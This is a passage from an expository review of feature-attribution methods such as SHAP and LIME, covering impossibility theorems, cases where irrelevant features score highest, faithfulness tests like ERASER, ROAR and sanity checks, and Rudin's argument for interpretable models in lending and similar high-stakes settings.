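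Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners what they did when methods disagreed, and found that they often relied on ad hoc rules. This is understandable, because there is usually no correct answer to check against. Mase and colleagues argue that comparing methods can't settle which definition of importance is right. They give the example of a candidate who loses an election by 10,000 votes when ten issues each lost her more than that. One of those issues lost her 11,000 votes, so it looks like the reason for her defeat if it is considered alone.

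Sarpong and Commey go further and say that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, since each follows from different assumptions. This holds for the example of the two credit bureaus, where interventional and conditional SHAP are both exact. It applies less to two runs of LIME that differ only because of sampling, since both estimate the same surrogate and at least one is inaccurate. More computing can reduce the disagreement between LIME runs, but choosing between the two SHAP results requires deciding what the explanation is for.

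A lender that leaves that decision until after it sees the results can try several methods, backgrounds and kernel widths, then publish the least embarrassing explanation. Every number in it will still be correctly calculated. Sarpong and Commey propose reporting a ten-item checklist of assumptions alongside the scores. An outsider could then repeat the calculation with other reasonable settings, but would not know how many the lender had tried. The checklist also would not catch every deliberate deception, because a developer can build an unfair model for which both LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations.

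## What an attribution does and does not imply about a model's behaviour

Suppose a lender always uses interventional SHAP with the same background rows and computes the scores exactly. If an applicant's income scored +10 and her years of employment scored zero, the scores alone don't show that a higher income would have helped even more or that her years of employment made no difference, though she will probably assume both.

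### Opposite models with the same score

This example uses SHAP to explain a single-feature model's output at $x=1$, with two background values, 0 and 2. A single feature can be added in only one order, so its SHAP score is the model's output at 1 minus its average output at 0 and 2. The table gives the outputs of two models whose graphs are straight lines between the values shown.

| Feature value | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
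|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Models A and B are mirror images. Both output 1 at $x=1$ and 0 at the two background values, so both get a score of 1. But a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's, so someone who knows only the score can't tell which effect the increase would have.

A third model could output 1 for every value between 0.5 and 1.5 and still score 1, so a high score doesn't show that small changes matter. A model can also score zero even though every change in the feature changes its output. For example, $f(x)=x$ outputs 1 at $x=1$, which is also its average output at 0 and 2, so its score is zero.

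### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that every attribution method with two common properties, completeness and linearity, has this problem. Completeness is the adding-up rule that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

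SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the input. LIME isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The theorem treats reading an explanation as a statistical test. Someone sees the scores and must decide between two claims about the model, for example that its output rises or that it falls as income moves within a distance $\delta$ of the applicant's actual income. Let $\mathcal F_0$ be the set of models that rise there and $\mathcal F_1$ the set that fall. Any way of reading the scores amounts to a rule $h$ that takes the list of scores $\Phi(f)$ and gives the probability of answering "falls". Its quality depends on two numbers:

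$$\text{specificity}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f))\big],\qquad \text{sensitivity}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the chance of a correct answer for the rising model on which the rule does worst, and sensitivity is the same for falling models. A perfect rule would score 1 on both. Tossing a coin gives ½ and ½, and always answering "falls" gives 0 and 1. Any rule that ignores the scores produces two numbers that add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that rules that use the scores can do no better:

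$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

The mirror-image models show why, because they have the same score and any rule must therefore answer "falls" with the same probability $p$ for both. The rule is right about A with probability $1-p$ and right about B with probability $p$, and these add up to 1. The harder part of the proof is showing that such a pair exists for any two behaviours someone might want to tell apart. It does this by leaving each model's behaviour near the applicant unchanged and tilting a straight section further away until the average background output produces the required score.

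This construction needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the background data must lie outside the neighbourhood, where the tilting happens. Second, the lender's type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight sections elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks with piecewise-linear neurons are flexible enough, but a linear regression is not, because it has the same slope everywhere. Anyone who knows the applicant's income and the average income in the background data can therefore calculate the regression's weight on income from income's attribution score, unless the two incomes are equal.

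The theorem covers interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, but they say it would need a different proof.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Specificity and sensitivity depend on the least favourable model in each set, and a network trained on real loans may be much better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by averaging over simple models. One example is $f(x)=ax^2-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x=1$, the slope is $2a-1$. If the background values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the SHAP score at that point is $a/4-1$. The slope and the score have opposite signs whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens in about 31% of draws. For a wider family of curves of this kind, Bilodeau and colleagues report a figure between 25% and 50%.

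But a reader who knew the formula could recover $a$ from the score and get the slope right every time. The scores in this example are uninformative only to someone who looks at the sign and knows nothing else about the model, as is usually true of a refused applicant.

### What happened with trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular data sets, including one on credit approval, and three image data sets. They trained ten neural networks on each and explained the outputs for 20 test examples per network. To find out how each network behaved, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the network's output.

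The experiments then tested whether the scores could predict how a model's output depends on a feature. The recourse task was to predict whether raising or lowering the feature would give a higher output. The spurious-features task was to predict whether the output responded unusually strongly to the feature. A hospital might want to know this about a watermark on an X-ray.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients (the model's slopes at the input), SmoothGrad (which averages the slopes at nearby points) and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks. This version of LIME made small random changes to the applicant's values instead of switching features off, so its coefficients also estimated nearby slopes. Both tasks are about small changes, so methods that measure slopes had an advantage. On the images, every method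 was close to guessing.

The recourse experiment probably makes SHAP look worse than it is. The experiment used the rule that a high score means the output will rise with the feature. This rule fails even for a linear model when the feature has a positive weight and the applicant's value is below average, because the score is then negative. Integrated Gradients generally did better when its baseline was the lowest value of every feature instead of the average. That fits this explanation, since no applicant's value can be below the lowest. A careful reader would compare each value with the average before interpreting the sign of its score.

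The theorem applies to careful readers too. The experiments are good evidence against reading direction directly from a chart, as many people do, but weaker evidence that trained networks are as bad as the worst case.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with the question to be answered, then running the model to answer it. A lender that wants to know whether a higher income would have helped an applicant can raise the income in the application, run the model again and check whether its output changes.

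For a single feature, this can take very few model calls. Suppose the lender wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% of its range can move the output by at least 1%, and knows the output never moves by a larger percentage than the feature does. If such a response exists, the output must differ from the original over at least a fifth of the values to be tried, because a 1% change in the output requires at least a 1% change in the feature. Testing eleven random values will then detect the response more than 90% of the time.

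The number of calls grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000. That is still only about a tenth of the 200,000 calls that Kernel SHAP needed for one applicant in the earlier example.

The drawback of testing changes on the model directly is that somebody has to know which changes to test. An applicant can't run the lender's model herself, and the lender may not guess which changes she could make. A list of attribution scores doesn't require that knowledge, and it can suggest which features to test first, but somebody still has to test them.

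### When an irrelevant feature scores highest

The theorem doesn't cover yes/no features, because they can't increase slightly, but people also draw conclusions from those features' scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Ruishan Liu and colleagues of eligibility rules, which a cancer trial either applies or drops. The analysis took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' relative survival.

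An attribution of zero can also mislead. In an example adapted from *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), a lender offers every existing customer a credit line of $1,000. It offers new customers $2,000 if they own their home and nothing if they rent.

| | Rents | Owns home |
|---|---|---|
| New customer | $0 | $2,000 |
| Existing customer | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An existing customer who owns her home gets an offer $1,000 higher than the baseline, a new customer who rents. Being an existing customer raises the offer by $1,000 if it is added before home ownership and lowers it by $1,000 if it is added after, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is zero. Owning a home raises the offer by $2,000 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so it gets the whole $1,000. Yet she would get the same offer if she rented, because her offer is determined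 by her being an existing customer, the feature with a Shapley value of zero.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that such scores are wrong. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. Being an existing customer guarantees the $1,000 by itself, so owning a home is irrelevant.

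The paper's main example has four yes/no features. Suppose a bank flags a loan application for review if it arrived online and failed exactly one of three automatic checks. An online application that passed all three is not flagged. Failing any one check would have got it flagged, but sending it by post would not. If all 16 combinations of features are equally common, "online" gets an exact SHAP score of +0.17 and each passed check gets −0.12, so the largest score goes to the only feature that is irrelevant to this decision.

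The bank flags three-eighths of online applications and none of the others, and the +0.17 for "online" reflects that difference. A defender could say that the signs make sense, since arriving online pushed towards a flag and the three passed checks outweighed it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because "online" plays no part in either producing the result or changing it. The difference in flag rates makes the defence stronger than they allow, but the +0.17 still misleads anyone who takes it to mean that the result for this application depended on how it arrived.

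Marques-Silva and Huang checked how common such cases are among the 65,534 yes/no functions of four yes/no features that don't always give the same answer. In 61.7% of these functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. The problem affected only about 10% of all inputs across the functions, and an irrelevant feature had the highest score for about one input in 630. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of answers that training is unlikely to produce, so the counts don't measure how often the problem arises in deployed models.

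The problem extends beyond small yes/no examples. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that it can occur with any number of yes/no variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example with two continuous features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that the reverse error can also occur, with a relevant feature scoring exactly zero.

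### Scores that respect relevance

Létoffé and colleagues trace the problem to the value function, not to Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) does too, but it still advises against using existing SHAP software wherever rigour is paramount.

Létoffé and colleagues keep the formula and replace the value function with

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if keeping the features in } S \text{ guarantees the output,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

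For numerical outputs, the user decides how large a change counts as a different output. A feature's score is then provably zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the credit-line example, being an existing customer scores 1 and owning a home scores 0. In the flagging example, each passed check scores ⅓ and "online" scores 0.

The new scores are never negative, so they don't show which features counted against an applicant. They also don't distinguish a guarantee that fails for one combination in a million from one that fails for half of them, and they count combinations that can't occur. In the earlier example of a model that reacts only to an impossible person with no children and a first-born boy, "no first-born boy" would get the full score of 1 for anyone without children.

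These scores are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing them is NP-hard, even for the circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores Arenas and colleagues could compute in polynomial time. A different formula wouldn't avoid this because, as *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out, anyone who had scores of this kind would know which features are relevant, and deciding that is NP-hard for some very simple classes of model.

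Létoffé and colleagues therefore also offer an approximation called sSHAP, which takes little computation. It replaces the model with one that outputs 1 when the original model gives the same answer as it gave for the applicant and 0 otherwise, then runs the ordinary SHAP software. On six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, ordinary SHAP scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and sSHAP never did. But if a model has only two possible outputs, the replacement at most reverses the signs of the scores. In the flagging example, "online" would still have the largest score.

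### Is a fair division an explanation?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues raise the more basic doubt of whether dividing credit fairly explains anything. They begin with Shapley's original linearity axiom, which they call additivity, and argue that the sum of two games has no particular meaning in this setting. The sum does have a meaning for an ensemble of trees whose outputs are added together. Rejecting the axiom would not rule out the Shapley formula, because Young derived the formula without it.

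A model that multiplies its features shows that equal attributions don't imply equal sensitivity, whichever axioms one prefers. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2$, and the two features are independent and average zero. If either feature is missing, the expected output is zero, so SHAP always splits the output equally between them. An input with $x_1=10$ and $x_2=0.1$ has an output of 1, and each feature scores ½. Raising $x_2$ by 1 would add 10 to the output, while raising $x_1$ by 1 would add only 0.1. The equal split is a reasonable division of credit, because the output needs both features, but it doesn't show this hundredfold difference to someone deciding which feature to change.

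Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP scores also make a comparison, between the model's output and its average output, but people seldom have that average in mind. In the example of the two credit bureaus, a refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her, but SHAP compares her result with the average of ½, an output that no applicant can receive.

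Even when the background data provide a sensible comparison, a SHAP score doesn't show whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the model's output. Take the model $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, with background values drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its average output is 0, so at $x=1$ the SHAP score is +2. The output peaks at $x=1$, so any change to $x would lower it, even though the above-average value and positive score suggest that raising $x$ would increase it.

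They also object that averaging over every coalition blurs the difference between necessary causes and merely sufficient ones. They describe a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both, people prefer to cite the temperature, because its wings would have been normal at another temperature but still long with only one of the mutations.

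Shapley's formula handles this case better than the objection implies, because its ranking matches what people say. If the baseline is a beetle that has neither mutation and lives at another temperature, the formula gives the temperature ⅔ of the credit and each mutation ⅙. But a reader who sees ⅙ next to a mutation would not guess that removing that mutation alone changes nothing.

### What can safely be inferred

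Defenders of SHAP can accept most of these examples and reply that the scores correctly measure something else. Caraker and colleagues say that their theorem about correlated features is not a criticism of SHAP, because SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) distinguishes explaining a prediction relative to background data from explaining how to reach a better one.

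The method is for the second task. It takes the applicant's current application and a specific improved version, then divides the change in the model's output among the features that differ. When two features have a joint effect, it gives more credit to the one that triggers that effect earlier. On the German Credit data, this ranked features differently from an equal split of joint effects in 12.3% of cases.

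The comparison is now the right one for the applicant, but the scores still divide up the combined effect of making every change. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2+x_1+x_2+1$ and both features go from 0 to 1. The output rises from 1 to 4, and each feature gets a score of 1.5. An applicant who made only one of the two changes would raise the output by 1.

In a model that adds up separate functions of its features, a feature's interventional SHAP score is how much the output would fall, on average, if the lender replaced the applicant's value for that feature with a random past applicant's. The other features don't affect this amount. The mirror-image models show that even in such a model, the score doesn't reveal the effect of a small change in the feature.

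Scores for many inputs support stronger conclusions than a score for one. In a one-feature model, the SHAP score at each value is the output minus the average output, so plotting the scores across all values reproduces the shape of the model's output curve. A score of zero at one value means only that the output there equals the average, while a score of zero at every value means that the model ignores the feature.

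Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a data set and drop the features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that, with two or more features, this can drop one that affects the output. In its counterexample, all the data lie on a ring and the output varies with both features, but the first feature has a score of zero at every point on the ring. This happens because interventional SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, where the outputs exactly cancel the feature's effect.

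The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that every feature varies independently of the others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a feature with a small average score on the shuffled data can be dropped with little effect on the model's output. The guarantee applies to Kernel SHAP even when its estimates of the true Shapley values are poor. The shuffled rows will include people who couldn't exist, so a scientist may keep a feature that affects the output only for those people.

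## Whether an explanation can be faithful, and how that is tested

An explanation of a neural network usually can't be checked against a known answer, as a weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, because the actual causes of the network's output are rarely known.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against grading an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with reasons that people have marked as correct, because an explanation should show the model's actual reasons even when the model is wrong. If a lender's model refuses an applicant because of a stray character in her address, a person marking up her file would probably highlight her debts. A faithful explanation would point to the address and so get a poor grade.

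Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, and each test depends on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg identify one assumption that two models must reason in the same way if they make the same decisions, so a faithful method should explain them alike. Suppose one model uses only the first credit bureau's report, another uses only the second, and the reports always agree. The models make the same decision about every real applicant, but interventional SHAP correctly credits a different report in each, so it fails the test.

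### Deleting what scored highest

The most common test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, use two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r).$$

Here $m(x)$ is the probability that the model gives its original answer for the full text $x$, $r$ is the set of words the explanation picks out, and $x\setminus r$ is the text without them. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because deleting its words removes what the model relied on, and low sufficiency, because those words alone keep the probability from falling much.

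Suppose an applicant's file contains the phrases "missed four payments", "went into default" and "works as a nurse", and the model gives a 0.90 probability of refusal. The table shows grades for four possible explanations, based on invented probabilities.

| Phrases in the explanation | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
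| Missed four payments | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Went into default | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Both of these | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| Works as a nurse | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The explanation that names both problems scores well on both measures, and the one that names her job scores badly on both. But an explanation that names only one of the problems scores low on comprehensiveness, because the other problem is enough for a refusal. Someone who looked only at the comprehensiveness column might conclude that the default hardly mattered.

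The result also depends on how many words the tester deletes. To avoid choosing one number, the tester can delete features in order of score, highest first, and plot the output at each step as a deletion curve. DeYoung and colleagues average the drop after deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. In the example, deleting the missed payments and then the default gives drops of 0.10 and 0.70, while deleting her job and then the default gives drops of −0.02 and 0.02. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with an empty input and adds the highest-scoring features first. If the explanation is good, the probability rises quickly.

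LIME did well on these tests. DeYoung and colleagues compared it with gradients, random scores and attention weights, which are numbers a network calculates to set how much each word contributes to the next step. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of seven data sets. On film reviews it scored 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Attention matched the words people had highlighted in those reviews better than LIME did, so it was more plausible but less faithful by this measure.

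This is good evidence that LIME's scores contain real information about the model. But LIME has an advantage on a test that deletes words, because it calculates its scores by deleting words and fitting the results. SHAP has a similar advantage on a measure of whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Sarpong and Commey note that methods whose scores add up this way by design pass trivially.

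### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Deletion can also lower a model's accuracy just by making the input unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier that was right 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar appearance of the photographs rather than from lost information.

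The ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) test removes the pixels that an explanation method scores highest from all the training and test images, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the method's grade. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random scores. A later paper, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), ran the test on DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, using small photographs. Accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

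These results are weaker evidence against the explanations than they appear, because ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one that was explained. In the example of the two credit bureaus, the correct explanation of a model that uses only the first report attributes its predictions entirely to that report. If the lender removes that report and retrains, the new model learns to use the second report and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation would get the worst possible score.

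Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can delay the fall in accuracy, and recommend removing features in several stages to detect this. To defend retraining, they used an artificial data set of 16 features, only four of which help predict the answer. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, which made a bad ranking look good. When they retrained, accuracy stayed level until they reached the four informative features.

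However, all 16 features in that data set share a common source of noise, and a least-squares model uses the 12 uninformative features to cancel the noise in the other four. Removing the 12 therefore harms the trained model, although a model retrained without them can cancel the noise using the four alone. The ranking was the worst possible for studying the data, but not for explaining that model.

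An explanation can also score well on ROAR because of the shape of the region it highlights. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using the model to choose which pixels. The retrained model's accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. Accuracy fell further with the rectangle because it can hide a whole bird, whereas a bird is still visible between scattered pixels.

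Blurring a method's scores into larger patches can therefore improve its test result. Blurring uses only the scores, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three data sets. Some differences were small, and the 81 comparisons overlap, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found the same effect after smoothing one method's scores. Song and colleagues also tested ROAD, a variant intended to fix other problems with ROAR, and blurring helped in 78 of 81 comparisons.

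Retraining also takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered data sets and trained five models on each. Repeating this for a large language model would be impractical.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a more modest test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps highlight the pixels that an attribution method identifies as important. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and checked whether the map changed. If the map stays the same after every layer has been randomized, it can't be showing what the network learned.

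Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed as the network was randomized. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a photograph without using a trained model. Plain gradients passed, and Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores was lost almost at once, which a person comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed.

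Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels, so they had learned something quite different from a normal network. When applied to these networks, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as people would expect for a working classifier.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that such failures can come from the choice of images. A standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. They added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to identify, and its maps differed from those for a random network.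 It also passed the test on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one photograph determined the answer.

The reply shows that Guided Backpropagation doesn't always ignore the model, but it also makes the test less useful. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Passing shows that a method's scores depend on the model, but not that they describe it correctly. A method that turned a network's weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because scrambling the weights would change the numbers. LIME and SHAP should usually pass too, because they compute their scores from the model's outputs, which change when the weights are scrambled.

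### Building a model with a known answer

Researchers can control what a model learns so that they don't have to guess which features it uses. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues altered data sets so that they would know which features a model had to use. They found deficiencies in saliency maps, attention weights and models that select a passage of text to explain their predictions. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) takes a looser approach, training pairs of models so that a feature is known to matter more to one than to the other.

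A model may not use a clue planted in its data. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes images whose correct label depended on objects both in the centre and at the edge. A network learned to label them with 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly gave the central objects no credit would have failed a test based on the data. *AttributionLab* therefore sets the network's weights by hand as well, so that the features it uses are known. The paper acknowledges that a method might do well on hand-built networks but badly on trained ones.

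Knowing exactly how a model works doesn't always settle what its attribution scores should be. Interventional and conditional SHAP divide the credit differently even for the simple model that uses only the first bureau's report. A test with known answers can catch a method that credits a feature the model ignores, provided everyone agrees that this is a mistake.

### What happens as language models grow

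One fear is that LIME gets less faithful as models get larger. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) tested four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a language model used for classification, with between 22 million and 304 million parameters. In two of the three data sets, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral. The third, CoS-e, consists of multiple-choice questions. The study used LIME to explain each model's predictions on 100 test examples per data set. The last column shows how far LIME's top words overlapped with words that people had highlighted, where 1 is a perfect match.

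| Data set | Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Overlap with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Smallest | 0.878 | 0.785 | No highlights |
| MNLI | Largest | 0.902 | 0.823 | No highlights |
| e-SNLI | Smallest | 0.920 | 0.726 | 0.282 |
| e-SNLI | Largest | 0.932 | 0.778 | 0.256 |
| CoS-e | Smallest | 0.331 | 0.304 | 0.233 |
| CoS-e | Largest | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.230 |

Accuracy and comprehensiveness rose with model size, while the explanations' agreement with people stayed about the same. Heyen and colleagues took the flat agreement as a sign that LIME's explanations didn't match what the models were doing. That doesn't follow, because a larger model may rely on different words from people, and a faithful explanation would then disagree with them.

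The rise in comprehensiveness is weak evidence too. It was about one standard error on MNLI, though about three on CoS-e. A model that starts out more confident also has more probability to lose when words are deleted. Heyen and colleagues also doubted whether the measure suits the task. If the two sentences are "A woman plays guitar" and "The woman is famous", the right answer is "neutral", and it usually stays neutral whichever words are deleted. Comprehensiveness was lower for neutral pairs than for contradictions. They also cite a comparison by Chan and colleagues, in which six faithfulness measures sometimes led to contradictory conclusions.

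The study is now mainly of historical interest because its largest model is tiny by current standards. Newer work uses somewhat larger models but keeps the same kind of test. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its method, which also traces influence through the text the model has already written, beat a simpler way of combining the same scores in all 40 deletion tests on two data sets, by 11% on average. These results don't establish whether either method is faithful enough to rely on, or whether faithfulness changes with model size.

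Deletion tests also have new problems with these models. Some measures partially hide each word, keeping more of it if its score is higher. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that this can be unfair to methods whose scores are lower on average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 rank three words in the same order as 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the first set would keep 80% of the text and the second only 20%. The paper rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same amount.

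When a model writes text instead of choosing a label, the tester must also decide what counts as a change in the output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested explanations of generated biographies. Deleting the sentences that an explanation ranked highest had a limited effect, because the models could write plausible text from memory. LIME and simple word matching did better when the tester compared texts with a measure that rewards shared wording, so their advantage may be due more to the measure than to the model's behavior.

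### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Since no test can certify an explanation, some researchers argue that people should stop relying on post-hoc explanations for important decisions. The best-known argument for this is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Some of its premises are stronger than others.

The first premise is that an explanation can't be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the model. This is convincing when the explanation is a surrogate for the whole model, since a lender with five rules that reproduce every decision of a neural network should use the rules instead. It is less convincing for an explanation of one decision, because a network with piecewise-linear neurons is exactly linear in a small region around most inputs. A short list of slopes can describe the network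 perfectly in that region without replacing it elsewhere.

Next, Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so nobody can trust it. A lender can partly answer this objection by running both the surrogate and the model on the applicant in question and discarding the explanation if they disagree. But this doesn't answer Rudin's third and strongest premise, that agreement on the decision doesn't show that the explanation gives the right reasons for it.

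Rudin's example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, and that race could matter in the linear model only because it is correlated with them. Interventional SHAP avoids this mistake, but it requires running the model on altered inputs, which outsiders often can't do with a proprietary tool.

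Rudin also argues that explanations leave out too much. She shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute. The maps look almost the same, and both show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

The last premise is that society can do without black boxes because interpretable models are usually just as accurate. Rudin reports that a model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In her work on New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and understanding the results helped the team correct errors in the data. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73%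 of forms will contain at least one.

This evidence comes from data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, though she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into those models too. Her case is therefore strong for a lender that scores income, debt and years employed, but much weaker for one whose model must process a long file of letters and bank statements. The second lender could extract the facts with a language model and then decide by a short list of rules, but nobody could fully explain how the model extracted the facts.

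Rudin proposes calling the outputs of most explanation methods "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A refused applicant would then be less likely to mistake them for an account of how the model produced the decision, though the new name wouldn't make them more accurate.

### Faithful enough, and for which question

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation loses information. A model can reach a decision in more ways than there are short explanations, so some different processes must share the same explanation. Critics will therefore always be able to find a case where a method fails, as the impossibility theorems also suggest. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and, unlike Rudin, conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs.

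This is a sensible way to treat approximations. Engineers use approximate maps and measurements, but they know roughly how large the errors are, and the tests above don't yet provide such estimates for explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg left the criteria for others to develop. An average over many cases is also little help to a person whose own explanation is wrong, so measuring faithfulness for groups of similar inputs would be more useful to applicants.

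Other researchers make the standard depend on a stated question. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of a specified set of changes to within a specified tolerance. In the loan example from the first section, the lender can replace some of the applicant's values with those of past applicants. The table compares the real change in her score with two predictions, one from her SHAP scores of +10, −17 and +1, and one from leave-one-out, which gives +6, −24 and 0.

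| Values replaced | Real change | SHAP's prediction | Leave-one-out's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −6 | −10 | −6 |
| Debt | +24 | +17 | +24 |
| Years employed | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Income and debt | +6 | +7 | +18 |
| Income and years employed | −6 | −11 | −6 |
| Debt and years employed | +18 | +16 | +24 |
| All three | +6 | +6 | +18 |

Leave-one-out has no error when one value is replaced, but it can be 12 points out when several values change together. SHAP is never more than 7 points out, so it is faithful for every change in the table with a tolerance of 7 points, but not with a tolerance of 5. Whether either method is faithful depends on the question and the tolerance, and a lender that stated both could say exactly what its scores can be used for.

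Stating which question an explanation answers helps only if the reader has that question. The applicant wants to know what would happen if she paid off part of her debt, and she can't learn that from any row of the table. A lender could also choose the question after seeing which one its explanation answers best.

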